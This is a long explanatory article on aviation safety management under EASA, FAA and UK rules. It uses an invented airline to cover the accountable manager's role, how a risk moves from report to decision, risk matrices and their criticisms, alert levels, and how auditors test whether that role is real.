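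The regulators are probably right to withhold a permanent veto, mainly because it would weaken the accountability of the managers who control the work. A temporary hold would be a better compromise, letting the safety manager stop an activity until the accountable manager decided whether it should continue and wrote down the reasons. The accountable manager would keep the final say, and the other managers would still be responsible for their own risks. An operator could adopt this under the current rules, though it would need a deputy to decide when the accountable manager is asleep or on a flight. Sending the written reasons to the company's directors would also give the safety manager something close to an appeal.

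### Smaller operators

In Europe, an operator counts as complex if more than 20 full-time-equivalent staff work on the regulated activity. EASA says a smaller operator may also be complex if, for example, it contracts out much of its work, flies several types of aircraft, or operates offshore or in mountains. A helicopter company with 12 staff that flies to oil platforms could therefore need the full structure. The operator assesses its own complexity, and the authority can challenge that assessment.

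A non-complex operator doesn't need a safety review board. Its safety manager can be the accountable manager or someone with an operational job, according to EASA's *How can an NCC operator establish if its organisation is complex* (2017), which is for non-commercial operators of complex aircraft. The accountable manager can also be the compliance monitoring manager if they have the necessary competence and the internal audits are independent. The operator can use simple checklists instead of more elaborate risk management tools.

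One person can therefore hold all three posts. Direct access to the accountable manager is then no safeguard, because there is no second person to disagree. Independence has to come from the audits, and EASA lets operators use outside auditors, who work under the compliance monitoring manager's responsibility. A small operator whose owner holds every post should probably use an outside auditor even if an employee could do the audit, because the employee would be auditing the boss.

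The FAA has no equivalent of the 20-person threshold, but it has said a small airline could rely on temporary committees, with the Director of Safety as the only support staff. Under section 119.65, the FAA may also approve fewer or different management posts if the airline shows it can still operate with the highest degree of safety.

For charter and air tour businesses, section 5.9(e) exempts a pilot who personally does everything needed for the safe operation of the aircraft. Besides the duties to designate safety managers and communicate the policy, the FAA removes those to:

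- write policies on employee reporting and discipline
- define the safety accountability of other managers and employees
- identify which levels of management may accept risk
- delegate authority and assign employees' tasks in an emergency
- run a confidential reporting system

All of these need at least one other person. A pilot who employs a mechanic would probably fall outside the exemption, because it covers only a "sole individual" doing the work. An exempt pilot must still set safety objectives, analyse hazards, investigate incidents and audit the operation, with no colleague to check the results.

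## Taking a safety risk from report to decision

Management learns of most safety problems through an employee's report or a change in the data, and only a few need the accountable manager's decision. Tarn Air, the invented airline with 25 regional aircraft, can illustrate how a problem gets to that manager.

Suppose a first officer reports that air traffic controllers at one airport often give crews a shortcut to the runway, which leaves the aircraft too high and too fast for the distance remaining. This can lead to an unstable approach, in which the aircraft has not reached the right speed, descent rate and flap setting by a set height. The crew should then climb away and try again, because an aircraft that lands from an unstable approach may run off the end of the runway.

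| Step | US rule | EU air operations rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 5.71(a)(7) | Regulation 376/2014, a separate law on occurrence reporting |
| Analysis | 5.51 and 5.53 | ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) |
| Warning to other organisations | 5.57 | GM4 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) |
| Risk rating | 5.55(a) and (b) | ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) |
| Choice of control | 5.55(c) and (d) | ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) |
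| Risk acceptance | 5.23(b) | AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) |
| Follow-up | 5.71, 5.73 and 5.75 | ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) |
| Record | 5.97 | ORO.GEN.220 |

### The confidential report

The FAA requires confidential reporting. In a confidential system, a designated custodian knows who the reporter is, so Tarn Air's custodian can phone the first officer and learn that the short cuts mostly happen in the evening. ICAO explains that in an anonymous system, nobody can ask the reporter for more detail or give feedback. It regards a rise in confidential reports and a fall in anonymous ones as a sign of a healthier safety culture. That culture depends partly on the airline's just culture policy.

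The number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. ICAO warns that voluntary reports may be emotional or serve the reporter's own aims, and that changes in working practices or legal protection can alter how much people report. Ten reports about one airport could mean that approaches there have become worse, or that one captain has urged colleagues to file reports. Tarn Air's safety manager therefore checks the aircraft's recorded flight data.

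### Indicators and alert levels

A safety performance indicator is a measure that an organisation tracks over time. ICAO uses runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, to explain how indicators fit together. The number of excursions per 1,000 landings is a lagging indicator because it counts the outcome the airline wants to avoid. The number of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings measures a precursor to excursions. The percentage of pilots trained in stable approaches is a leading indicator because it measures something the airline does in advance.

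An alert level, which ICAO's manual calls a trigger, is a value of the indicator at which someone has to look into the problem. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* sets three alert lines for the coming period at one, two and three standard deviations (SD) above the average of the preceding period. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their average:

SD = √(Σ(x − μ)² ÷ N)

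Here x is each reading, μ is the average and N is the number of readings. In ICAO's example, the annual rates are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3.0 and each reading is 0.5 away from it, so the SD is 0.5 and the lines are at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5.

Tarn Air averaged 4.0 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings last year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between months. Its alert lines are one, two and three standard deviations above that average, at 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The rates for the next three months were 4.7, 5.1 and 5.2.

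The alerts these readings trigger depend on the edition of ICAO's manual. The fourth edition, from 2018, gives an example with levels at +1 SD, +2 SD and beyond +2 SD. It suggests matching these to levels of management and urgency, and its passage on triggers has no rule about consecutive readings. Such a rule is usually traced to the third edition, ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2013). Under that rule, one reading above +3 SD, two in a row above +2 SD, or three in a row above +1 SD triggers an alert.

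| Month | Rate | Fourth edition's example | Consecutive-readings rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | Above +1 SD | No alert |
| 2 | 5.1 | Above +2 SD | No alert |
| 3 | 5.2 | Above +2 SD | Alert: two in a row above +2 SD, and three in a row above +1 SD |

The fourth edition's method gives Tarn Air two months' more warning but produces more false alarms. If monthly rates follow a normal distribution, about 16% of months, or roughly two a year, will be above the first line even when nothing has changed. Three in a row would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. An airline could sensibly use both methods, with the safety manager looking into any single reading above a line and the safety review board discussing any run of them.

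ICAO does not treat an alert as proof of failure, and Annex 19 does not require a trigger for every indicator. The standard-deviation method was meant for technical systems such as engines, which produce plenty of data, and ICAO considers it less reliable where people are involved. Part 5 requires monitoring but does not mention standard deviations.

This guidance may soon change. IFATCA's *B.3.1.11 SMP* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that the manual's fifth edition has been delayed to the first half of 2026. ICAO has expanded the fourth edition's material on collecting and analysing data and moved it to the *Safety Intelligence Manual (Doc 10159)*.

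### Analysing the hazard

When monitoring finds a new hazard, section 5.51(d) requires the airline to return to risk management. Under section 5.53, it must then consider the system's purpose, operating environment, procedures, people, equipment and interfaces. Tarn Air must therefore look at the airports and their traffic, its descent procedures, its crews' training and the controllers' instructions. The flight data show the same pattern at four airports.

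ICAO advises separating a hazard from its consequences. Tarn Air's hazard is the short cut that leaves too little distance to descend, and the possible consequences are an unstable approach and then a runway excursion. If the safety manager had entered "unstable approaches" as the hazard, the obvious remedy would have been to retrain the pilots. Entering the short cut instead prompts the airline to involve the controllers too.

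The FAA requires the airline to notify any "interfacing person" it knows could address the hazard, in this case the air traffic control provider. EASA covers interfaces in guidance, which advises making only one party responsible for each aspect of an arrangement. Otherwise the airline may wait for the controllers to change their routings while the controllers wait for the airline to retrain its crews.

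### Rating the risk

In ICAO's manual, a risk's rating combines the likelihood of a consequence, from 1 to 5, with its severity, from A to E. A is catastrophic, meaning a destroyed aircraft or multiple deaths. B covers serious injuries and major equipment damage, C covers serious incidents, D covers minor incidents, and E covers events with few consequences. The matrix below combines ICAO's two example tables.

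| Likelihood | A Catastrophic | B Hazardous | C Major | D Minor | E Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4 Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3 Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2 Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
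| 1 Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must act immediately to reduce it or stop the activity. It can carry on with a tolerable risk if suitable controls are in place, though a manager may have to formally accept the risk. An acceptable risk requires no further action.

ICAO tells assessors to take the worst foreseeable outcome into account, so Tarn Air's severity is A. For likelihood, ICAO describes "remote" as unlikely but possible, with rare past occurrences, and "improbable" as very unlikely, with no known occurrence. The safety manager chooses "remote", because other airlines' aircraft have overrun runways after unstable approaches. The head of flight operations prefers "improbable", because no Tarn Air aircraft ever has. ICAO's table doesn't specify whether other airlines' history counts.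 A rating of "remote" makes the risk 3A, which is intolerable, while "improbable" makes it 2A, which is tolerable.

The safety manager has the better argument, because a 25-aircraft airline makes too few flights for its own clean record to be much evidence about the risk of a rare accident.

### Choosing a control and accepting the risk

ICAO groups controls into avoiding the activity, reducing its frequency or consequences, and segregation, which means isolating the effects or adding a backup. It suggests comparing possible controls on nine points, including cost, practicality, durability, the time they take and any new hazards they create. Section 5.55(d) also requires the airline to evaluate, before introducing a control, whether the risk will be acceptable with it in place. The airline can later compare this prediction with the results.

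Someone then has to accept the risk that remains. Section 5.23(b) leaves each airline to decide which levels of management may do so. EASA's acceptable means of compliance ask complex operators for much the same. Tarn Air's invented policy is simple:

- a department manager may accept a risk rated acceptable
- the head of flight operations or maintenance may accept a tolerable one
- nobody may accept an intolerable one, and the accountable manager decides how to reduce it or whether to stop the activity

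The head of flight operations can spend up to €100,000, but extra simulator training for every pilot would cost €600,000, so the decision goes to the chief executive, as accountable manager. Suppose Tarn Air's parent company has already passed the resolution on safety spending, so the chief executive doesn't need its consent.

### What the safety review board sees

The board's paper should fit on two pages. It charts the three readings against the alert lines and gives the number of events behind them. Tarn Air makes about 7,500 landings a month, so a rise from 4.0 to 5.2 per 1,000 means 39 unstable approaches a month instead of 30. The paper summarises the first officer's report without identifying its author. It also gives both ratings, the reasons for each, and four options.

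| Option | Expected result | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Train every pilot, for €600,000 | 2A after six months, but 3A until then | Approved budget, training plan, predicted rating and review date |
| Have crews decline short cuts indefinitely, for €50,000 a month in fuel and delays | 2A at once | Dated instruction to crews, with reasons and monthly costs |
| Decline short cuts until the training is complete, for €900,000 in total | 2A at once, and without the delays after six months | All of the above, plus the condition for lifting the instruction |
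| Change nothing and keep watching | 3A | Signed decision that breaks the airline's own policy, or a new rating of 2A with reasons |

Training alone would leave the airline with an intolerable risk for six months. The head of flight operations could order crews that afternoon to decline short cuts, because the first month would cost less than €100,000. Over 18 months, declining short cuts would cost as much as the combined option, and more after that. It also depends on crews continuing to refuse a convenient routing when they are running late, so it may not last.

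The chief executive should choose the combined option, though the case for it is not overwhelming, because nobody knows how much the training will help. If the controllers change their routings within a month, most of the €600,000 may be unnecessary. The airline could therefore first train the crews who fly to the four airports, and review the rest of the programme after three months.

### Follow-up and records

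Section 5.73 requires the airline to assess whether its controls work, including through reviews by the accountable manager. Section 5.75 requires a process for correcting any deficiencies. Tarn Air tracks both the percentage of pilots trained and the unstable approach rate. It agrees in advance to close the action only after the rate has stayed below 4.5 for three consecutive months. If every pilot has completed the course and the rate is still 5.2, the training has not worked and the action stays open.

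Pilots also need to hear the reason for the new instruction, or they may see it as a waste of fuel.

Under Part 5, an airline must keep the outputs of risk management for as long as the related risk control remains relevant, the outputs of safety assurance for at least five years, and its safety communications and hazard notices for at least 24 months. In Europe, EASA requires airlines to keep records for five years after each record was created or last amended, unless the relevant rules set another period.

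The American wording ties the retention period to a control's relevance, which is awkward when the airline rejects the control. If the chief executive refuses the training and adopts nothing else, there is no control on which to base the period. Yet after an accident, the record of that refusal may be the first document investigators want. An airline should keep it for as long as the hazard exists, along with the rejected options and the assumptions behind the rating, which ICAO advises documenting in any case.

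### Criticisms of the risk matrix

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He argued that they give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. He also found that a matrix can do worse than random choice where frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as is broadly true in aviation.

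Invented figures can illustrate the reversal. Suppose an airline defines "remote" as one to ten accidents per ten million flights, and "improbable" as 0.1 to one. One hazard would cause 1.1 accidents per ten million flights, each killing four people, or 4.4 expected deaths. Another would cause 0.9 accidents, each killing 70 people, or 63 expected deaths. The first is rated 3A and intolerable, while the second is rated 2A and tolerable, although it would cause about 14 times as many expected deaths.

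A matrix also rates hazards one at a time. An airline with 30 hazards rated 2A has 30 tolerable risks, but the matrix doesn't show whether all of them together are tolerable. Another flaw is that the categories in ICAO's likelihood table refer partly to the past. Simulator training may make an accident less likely, but it can't change "has occurred rarely" to "not known to have occurred". An assessor who wants to credit the training with lowering the likelihood therefore has to ignore the table's bracketed words about past occurrences.

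Defenders of the matrix have reasonable replies. ICAO presents its tables only as examples, tells organisations to adapt them, and suggests numerical definitions where the data allow. It also wants assessors to consider the quality of their data when they judge tolerability. Small airlines rarely have enough accidents or near misses to calculate probabilities, so without a matrix they may rely on unrecorded opinion. Cox himself recommended using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating, rather than banning them.

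These replies justify using a matrix to sort a long list of hazards, but they make a weaker case for letting the rating decide who may accept a risk. If it does, one disputed step in likelihood can keep a potentially fatal hazard from reaching the accountable manager. Tarn Air should send every hazard with severity A to the chief executive unless its likelihood is 1. The chief executive would see more cases, but the head of flight operations could no longer accept such a risk by rating its likelihood "improbable".

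### How people can bend the process

The simplest way to avoid escalation is to lower the rating. A manager who would have to ask for €600,000 at 3A but can sign off the risk alone at 2A has a reason to prefer 2A. The manager needn't be dishonest to choose it, since both ratings at Tarn Air were arguable. Recording the safety manager's rating next to the final one at least makes the change visible. A manager could also get around the spending limit by splitting the training into six courses of €100,000 and approving each separately.

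Staff can also mark an action as closed without reducing the risk. Suppose Tarn Air emails its pilots a set of slides and records them all as trained. The leading indicator reaches 100%, but the pilots fly their approaches as before. EASA's sample form for audit findings at small operators guards against this by having the compliance monitoring manager verify the correction before signing to close the report. An airline could use the same second signature for its safety actions.

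Targets can make matters worse, especially when they affect managers' pay. For example, ICAO says that setting a maximum number of reports discourages people from reporting, while setting a minimum encourages trivial reports. A manager could also meet a target for unstable approaches by loosening the definition, for instance by checking the aircraft's speed at 500 feet instead of 1,000.

Each year's alert lines are calculated from the previous year's data, so they can move even if nobody manipulates them. Suppose Tarn Air does nothing after its three bad months, and the other nine months of the year repeat the old average and spread. The new average is 4.25 and the SD about 0.62, so next year's first two lines are roughly 4.9 and 5.5. A reading of 5.2, which was above the old second line, would then be above only the first. ICAO notes that more volatile data produce more lenient alert lines.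 An airline should keep the old lines until it has dealt with the cause of an alert.

Rare disasters are the hardest problem, because even an honest airline can miss them. Most airlines have no fatal accidents in a typical year. If Tarn Air used fatal accidents as its indicator, the average and SD would both be zero, so all three alert lines would be at zero and the first alert would come only after a fatal crash. Precursors such as unstable approaches help with accidents that the industry already understands, but they are little use against a failure that nobody has thought to count, such as a software fault that appears only in an unusual combination of conditions. A board whose indicators are all below their alert lines should therefore ask the safety manager which serious accidents those indicators would not predict.

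## Auditing whether the accountable manager's role is real

Tarn Air could hold every board meeting and keep every record while its chief executive just signs whatever the safety manager prepares. An auditor who checks only that the records exist would miss this. A better method is to pick a few serious risks and find out whether the accountable manager decided what to do about each one, funded that decision and learned whether it worked.

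### Documents to request

The auditor should ask for the complete risk register, because an airline that is asked for examples will naturally send its best ones. Several of the comparisons below come from EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023), a guide that helps European authorities judge how well an organisation manages safety.

| Document | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Safety policy and the accountable manager's job description | The powers they promise against the company's actual spending limits |
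| Spending limits and any parent company resolution | The limits against the largest safety and maintenance costs of recent years |
| Risk register, including old versions | Current ratings against earlier ones |
| Safety review board papers and minutes | What managers proposed against what the accountable manager decided |
| Budgets, payroll and refused requests | Planned staff and money against actual staff and money |
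| Internal audit reports | Internal findings against those of outside auditors, and this year's against last year's |

The old versions of the register can show whether a manager lowered a rating from 3A to 2A a week before the board met. The refused requests are probably the most useful item on the list and the one an airline is least likely to volunteer. If an accountable manager approves every request, the budget may be generous, or department heads may have stopped asking.

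### People to interview

The auditor should see the accountable manager alone and early in the visit, before anyone can supply the answers. Good questions have answers that the auditor can check later:

- What are the airline's most serious risks, and which has become worse this year?
- How much can you spend without anyone's permission?
- What did the safety manager last ask for that you refused?
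- When did you last stop or restrict an operation, and why?

EASA also wants evidence that the organisation has stopped activities when the risk was unacceptable. An airline that has stopped nothing for two years may have had no such risk. The auditor can test this by looking for intolerable ratings in the register and asking what happened in the days after each one.

The finance director can say whether the accountable manager's approval is enough to release money. The head of maintenance can say what the department requested last year and didn't get. A mechanic on the night shift will know what happened after the last safety report, though the chief executive may not. If their accounts conflict, an auditor can usually resolve the conflict by checking payment records and rosters.

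A signed policy shows that the accountable manager made a promise. A manager who acts on that promise also leaves evidence that is harder to create just for an audit, such as a purchase order dated soon after a board meeting, a cancelled flight, or an email asking why a control hasn't worked.

### EASA's four levels

EASA asks assessors to judge each part of a management system at four levels. A part is **present** if the organisation has documented it, and **suitable** if it fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks. It is **operating** if people use it and it produces an output, and **effective** if it achieves the desired outcome and improves safety. For example, a committee that meets every month is operating, but is effective only if its decisions make flying safer.

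EASA's entry on the accountable manager applies the levels as follows:

| Level | What EASA expects |
|---|---|
| Present | The organisation has appointed an accountable manager with full responsibility and ultimate accountability for the SMS |
| Suitable | The accountable manager controls resources, and the appointment fits the way the group runs its certificates |
| Operating | The accountable manager resources the SMS, understands the role, is accessible to staff and can stop an operation if the risk is unacceptable |
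| Effective | The accountable manager ensures that the organisation monitors and improves the SMS, and continuously promotes safety |

The expectation at the suitable level is stricter than the binding EU rule and closer to the American test, so Tarn Air's old €250,000 limit would have counted against it. But the tool isn't legally binding, as EASA explains on its website, and inspectors can issue findings only against the rules.

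The effective level is weaker than it looks, because an energetic chief executive who gives good speeches about safety could appear to meet much of it. Other entries help to correct this, since EASA also expects the accountable manager to know the organisation's significant risks and make informed decisions under the safety policy, and expects managers to anticipate shortages of staff and money.

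EASA warns several times against using the tool as a checklist. It also discourages authorities from treating scores as a pass mark, since chasing a score could damage the safety culture. An authority that uses scores should make them rise exponentially, so that "effective" earns far more points than "operating". This gives organisations a reason to aim higher, but it also attaches the most points to the least certain judgement.

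### How the result affects the interval between audits

Under the EU air operations rules, an authority normally has up to 24 months to complete its audits and inspections of an airline. EASA calls this period the oversight planning cycle. The authority may visit several times during the cycle, and may shorten it if the airline's safety performance declines.

The authority can extend the cycle to 36 months if the airline identifies and manages hazards effectively, has full control over changes, has no level 1 findings (the most serious kind) and has corrected other findings on time. It can extend the cycle to 48 months if the airline also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety performance and compliance to the authority.

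EASA's tool expresses these conditions as levels. Every process should be at least "operating", while hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change and compliance monitoring should be "effective". The accountable manager's entry only has to be "operating", so an airline could earn a longer cycle without an "effective" rating for that role. An authority would do better to require "effective" for the accountable manager too, because the other processes depend on money that this person releases.

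### The American and British methods

For existing charter and air tour operators, the FAA starts with a declaration from the operator that its SMS meets part 5. The accountable manager "or another senior member of management" must sign it, according to the FAA's *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2026), so the accountable manager's signature isn't required. An inspector acknowledges the declaration, but this doesn't mean the FAA has approved or accepted the SMS. The operator doesn't have to send its manual, and if it does, the inspector doesn't have to evaluate it immediately. Applicants for a new airline or charter certificate must have an SMS in place as part of certification.

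Real checking of the existing operators comes through routine surveillance. Inspectors record it in the Safety Assurance System, the FAA's oversight system for commercial operations, where they must also enter the accountable manager's name. In July, the FAA (2025) replaced some older questions in the system with new ones on how a company applied risk management and safety assurance to a particular part of its operation. The inspector chooses from these answers:

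- the processes were effective
- there were isolated instances when they were not
- there were several such instances
- there were systemic or significant problems, or a breach of the rules
- the inspector could not observe the processes
- the question did not apply

This scale counts failures, so it is easier to apply than EASA's, and it can locate a problem in maintenance or ground operations. However, its questions are about processes, so an inspector could answer them without meeting the accountable manager. For aircraft manufacturing, the FAA's *AIR Evaluation Data Collection Tool (DCT)* (2024) more directly requires evaluators to confirm that the accountable manager has adequate knowledge and plays an active role in directing action on safety. The FAA's *Order 8120.25* combines compliance audits, reviews during ordinary dealings with manufacturers, and a maturity assessment, which rates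 how advanced the SMS is.

Inspectors of airlines and charter operators also assess maturity, partly by observing leaders and operational decisions. The FAA (2026) uses the rating to decide where inspectors should spend their time and does not intend it to decide whether a company may expand. Companies therefore have less reason to stage good behavior for inspectors, but a poor rating is not itself grounds for refusing an airline permission to grow.

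The British approach is closer to EASA's. In the UK CAA's *SMS Evaluation Tool*, the organisation explains how it achieves each item, and the safety manager or accountable manager signs the form. CAA staff then assess it using the same four levels. Another UK CAA document has separate entries for the accountable manager, that person's suitability and the documented authority for the SMS. This makes it harder for an organisation to use an appointment letter alone to show that the manager has the power to act.

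Self-assessment saves inspectors time and makes the airline examine itself, but it also lets the airline choose the evidence. Inspectors should use the self-assessment form to prepare, then choose for themselves which decisions to trace.

### Grading findings and limiting a certificate

Under the EU air operations rules, a level 1 finding, the more serious of two levels, is a significant failure to comply that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight. Some failures are always level 1, including having no accountable manager and falsifying documents to obtain a certificate. The authority must immediately prohibit or limit the activities concerned. Depending on the extent of the problem, it can also limit, suspend or revoke the certificate until the organisation corrects the problem.

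A **level 2 finding** is a failure that could lower safety or endanger flight. The authority sets a deadline of up to three months, which it can extend if it agrees a satisfactory corrective action plan. The airline has to identify the root cause, propose a correction and show that it has made the correction. If the airline produces no acceptable plan or misses the deadline, the authority must raise the finding to level 1. An airline could therefore lose part of its certificate over a modest problem that it refused to fix.

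Having a figurehead isn't obviously the same as having no accountable manager. An inspector who found that the parent company made every decision would probably raise a level 2 finding, because the appointee lacks the authority the rule requires. This is the right starting point if the parent can grant that authority within weeks. If the parent refuses, the missed deadline leads to a level 1 finding anyway.

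EASA's advice on linking the assessment levels to these findings depends on how established the organisation's system is. At initial certification, every process must be present and suitable, or the authority should withhold the approval. Once the system is running and any transition period has ended, a process that isn't operating should lead to a finding. If it is operating but not effective, the inspector may record an observation to suggest an improvement. This would become a finding only if the organisation repeatedly ignored signs of failure or did nothing about them.

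Compliance and performance are harder to separate in practice. The binding rule requires an airline to verify that its risk controls are effective, so an airline that never checks them is breaking the rule, even if it holds every meeting. In its training slides on maintenance management, the UK CAA treats "present" and "suitable" as tests of compliance and "operating" and "effective" as tests of performance, then suggests an alternative reading in which an SMS must be effective to comply at all.

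The FAA doesn't use the two European levels or a standard three-month deadline. It generally agrees on a correction with a company that made an honest mistake and is willing to fix it, and reserves enforcement for deliberate, reckless or uncorrected failures. US law allows the FAA to amend, suspend or revoke a certificate when safety requires it. The company can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, and the appeal normally puts the order on hold unless the FAA has declared an emergency.

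An SMS is no defence to a breach in either system. The FAA tells its inspectors that a company can't formally accept a risk instead of complying, or use its SMS to delay a correction. If Tarn Air's board formally accepted the risk of a missed inspection, the airline would still have to do the inspection.

### Auditors who report to the person they audit

The compliance monitoring manager works for the accountable manager, who controls the auditors' budget and perhaps their careers. Auditors therefore need some courage to report that the accountable manager ignored warnings. Under EU guidance for balloon operators, reproduced by Balloonwiki, the accountable manager even decides what further action to take after an internal audit.

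The European provisions on direct access and independent audits protect an auditor from the head of maintenance, but they do little to protect the auditor from the accountable manager. The main protection in that case is the authority, which can interview staff and compare internal findings with its own. If internal auditors have never criticised top management and an outside auditor finds several problems in a week, the inspector should ask why.

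An airline could go beyond the rules by hiring an outside auditor to examine the accountable manager's role and report to the company's directors as well as to the manager. This would prevent the manager from hiding the report from them, but it is an imperfect solution because the directors may have approved the tight budget themselves.

### IOSA and USOAP

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the main global airline trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). IATA members must be on the IOSA register, and many other airlines join voluntarily. Registration normally lasts two years. An airline that fails a mandatory standard receives a finding and must correct the problem to register, while failing a recommended practice leads only to an observation.

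IOSA has traditionally tested whether an airline has documented and implemented each standard, including one on the accountable manager. This checks much of what EASA assesses from its "present" level to its "operating" level. IATA has since introduced a risk-based version that tailors the audit to the airline and adds a maturity assessment. EASA lets authorities give credit for this kind of industry accreditation. That is reasonable for documents and procedures, but an authority should trace the accountable manager's decisions itself, because it is the body that can suspend the certificate.

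ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) audits states. ICAO asks a long series of questions about matters such as a state's aviation law, inspectors and licensing, and calculates a score for "effective implementation":

Score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state could score 80% even if all 20 of its unsatisfactory answers out of 100 concerned how it inspects airlines. A good score is therefore weak evidence about any particular accountable manager. It mostly helps an outsider judge how much to trust the authority that accepted the manager's appointment.

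### An invented audit of Tarn Air

Suppose an inspector visits Tarn Air ten months after the board discussed unstable approaches. The parent company has guaranteed the chief executive's power to spend on safety. The inspector picks three risks rated 3A from the register and, for each one, looks for a board minute, a budget line and evidence that someone checked whether the action taken had worked.

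| Risk | Board minute | Budget line | Check of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cuts that cause unstable approaches | Chief executive approved pilot training and told crews to decline short cuts until it was complete | €600,000 for training and €290,000 for fuel and delays | 4.2, 4.4 and 4.1 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings in the three months after training |
| Missed inspections on the night shift | Chief executive approved four more mechanics | €300,000 a year, but payroll lists only two new mechanics | None by the airline |
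| Poor de-icing by a contractor at two airports | "Noted" | None | None |

The unstable approaches case supports a rating of "effective". The chief executive chose a control, it was funded, and the rate stayed below the agreed 4.5. The inspector also checks the dates, because crews were declining short cuts during the training, which could itself have lowered the rate. The three readings were taken after crews began accepting short cuts again, so they are better evidence that the course worked, though the controllers may also have changed their routings.

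The night shift case is mixed. The chief executive had the power to hire and used it, but recruitment stalled and nobody told the board. The inspector counts missed inspections in the maintenance records and finds they have fallen from six a month to three. Approval and funding are operating, but the airline failed to check the result, and that deserves a finding. The three inspections still missed each month also breach the maintenance rules, and the inspector should raise that separately, whatever the board decided about mechanics.

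The de-icing case fails. Tarn Air's policy doesn't let anyone accept a 3A risk, so the chief executive had to reduce it or stop the activity, but the response was only "Noted". In the interview, the chief executive doesn't remember the item, and the head of ground operations says the contractor promised to improve. The policy is present and suitable, but it isn't operating for this risk. The inspector would raise at least a level 2 finding, and a level 1 finding if aircraft were still leaving with ice on their wings.

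Averaging the three results would hide the worst one. If the same pattern had appeared in all three cases, it would support these conclusions:

| Highest level supported | Result of the trace | Likely consequence under EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The policy names the accountable manager, but the parent company makes the decisions | No approval for a new airline, and a finding for an existing one |
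| Suitable | The accountable manager has the power to act, but no decisions are on record | A finding once the airline is flying |
| Operating | The accountable manager decided, paid and had the results checked, but the risks barely fell | Usually an observation |
| Effective | The risks fell, or the accountable manager changed the control when they didn't | Support for a longer cycle, if the other conditions hold |

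If the results are mixed, the inspector should trace more risks before rating the accountable manager. Suppose Tarn Air has 30 risks on its register and has mishandled six of them. A random sample of three would miss all six about half the time, while a sample of ten would miss them only about 7% of the time. Choosing the highest-rated risks is still sensible, since those most need the accountable manager's attention, but the inspector should also add a few lower-rated risks, in case somebody has rated one too low, and some employee reports that never reached the register.

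### How reliable these audits are

There is little evidence that these audits are consistent. EASA's tool comes with no figures on how often two inspectors give the same airline the same level. EASA expects assessors to have training and on-the-job experience, and to hold regular discussions with one another. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), a group of aviation regulators, publishes the *Guide to the Safety Management System Inspector Competency Assessment Tool* (2024). Regulators evidently think the inspector's skill affects the result, but training inspectors doesn't measure how much they disagree.

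An authority could measure this quite cheaply by having two inspectors rate the same airline separately. Suppose they rate 20 items, each inspector gives 14 operating and six effective, and they agree on 14 of the 20. Agreement of 70% sounds respectable, but they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

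A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.29, a different inspector could easily give an airline a different rating, and perhaps a different audit cycle.

It is harder to test whether good ratings predict fewer accidents, because accidents are rare. Tarn Air makes about 90,000 flights a year. At an assumed rate of one accident per million flights, it would have one about every 11 years, which is too few to show whether its chief executive made a difference. Suppose a researcher followed 100 airlines of this size for five years, 50 rated "effective" and 50 rated "operating". If the effective group had half the accident rate of the operating group, the researcher would expect about 11 accidents in the effective group and 22 or 23 in the operating group. The study would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant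 difference.

IATA often reports lower accident rates for airlines on the IOSA register than for others. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the audit is the reason. Registered airlines may have newer fleets, more money or stricter national authorities, and an airline that expects to fail may never apply. A more convincing study would compare airlines' accident rates before and after registration, and do the same over that period for similar airlines that hadn't yet joined.

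Researchers could also use more frequent events, such as unstable approaches or overdue inspections. Recorded flight data and unannounced inspections would be better sources for these than the airline's own reports, because they don't depend on the airline's willingness to report.

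## What the accountable manager personally risks

Suppose one of Tarn Air's aircraft crashes because mechanics missed an inspection, and investigators learn that the airline hired only two of the four mechanics its chief executive had approved. The authority could restrict the airline's certificate and stop accepting the chief executive as accountable manager. The victims' families could sue, and a prosecutor could bring criminal charges. These consequences fall on different people, and only the loss of acceptance as accountable manager comes directly from holding the post.

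| Consequence | Who bears it | Whether it follows from being accountable manager |
|---|---|---|
| Action against the certificate | The organisation | No. The authority acts against whoever holds the certificate |
| Loss of the authority's acceptance | The accountable manager, who loses the post | Yes |
| Civil penalties or claims for damages | Usually the organisation, sometimes an individual | Mostly general law, though the post may help a claimant show who had a duty |
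| Criminal prosecution | Individuals and, in some countries, companies | No. The usual charges are general offences such as manslaughter |

A charter pilot who works alone is an exception to the first row. That pilot may personally hold the certificate, so losing it would end both the business and the pilot's job.

### Losing the post

An EU authority can more easily refuse an accountable manager than remove one. Changes to an airline's lines of accountability need the authority's approval, so it can block a candidate in advance. Once the manager is in place, the authority has to act against the airline, by raising findings and, if necessary, limiting its certificate. The airline may then decide that replacing the accountable manager is the quickest way to fix the problem.

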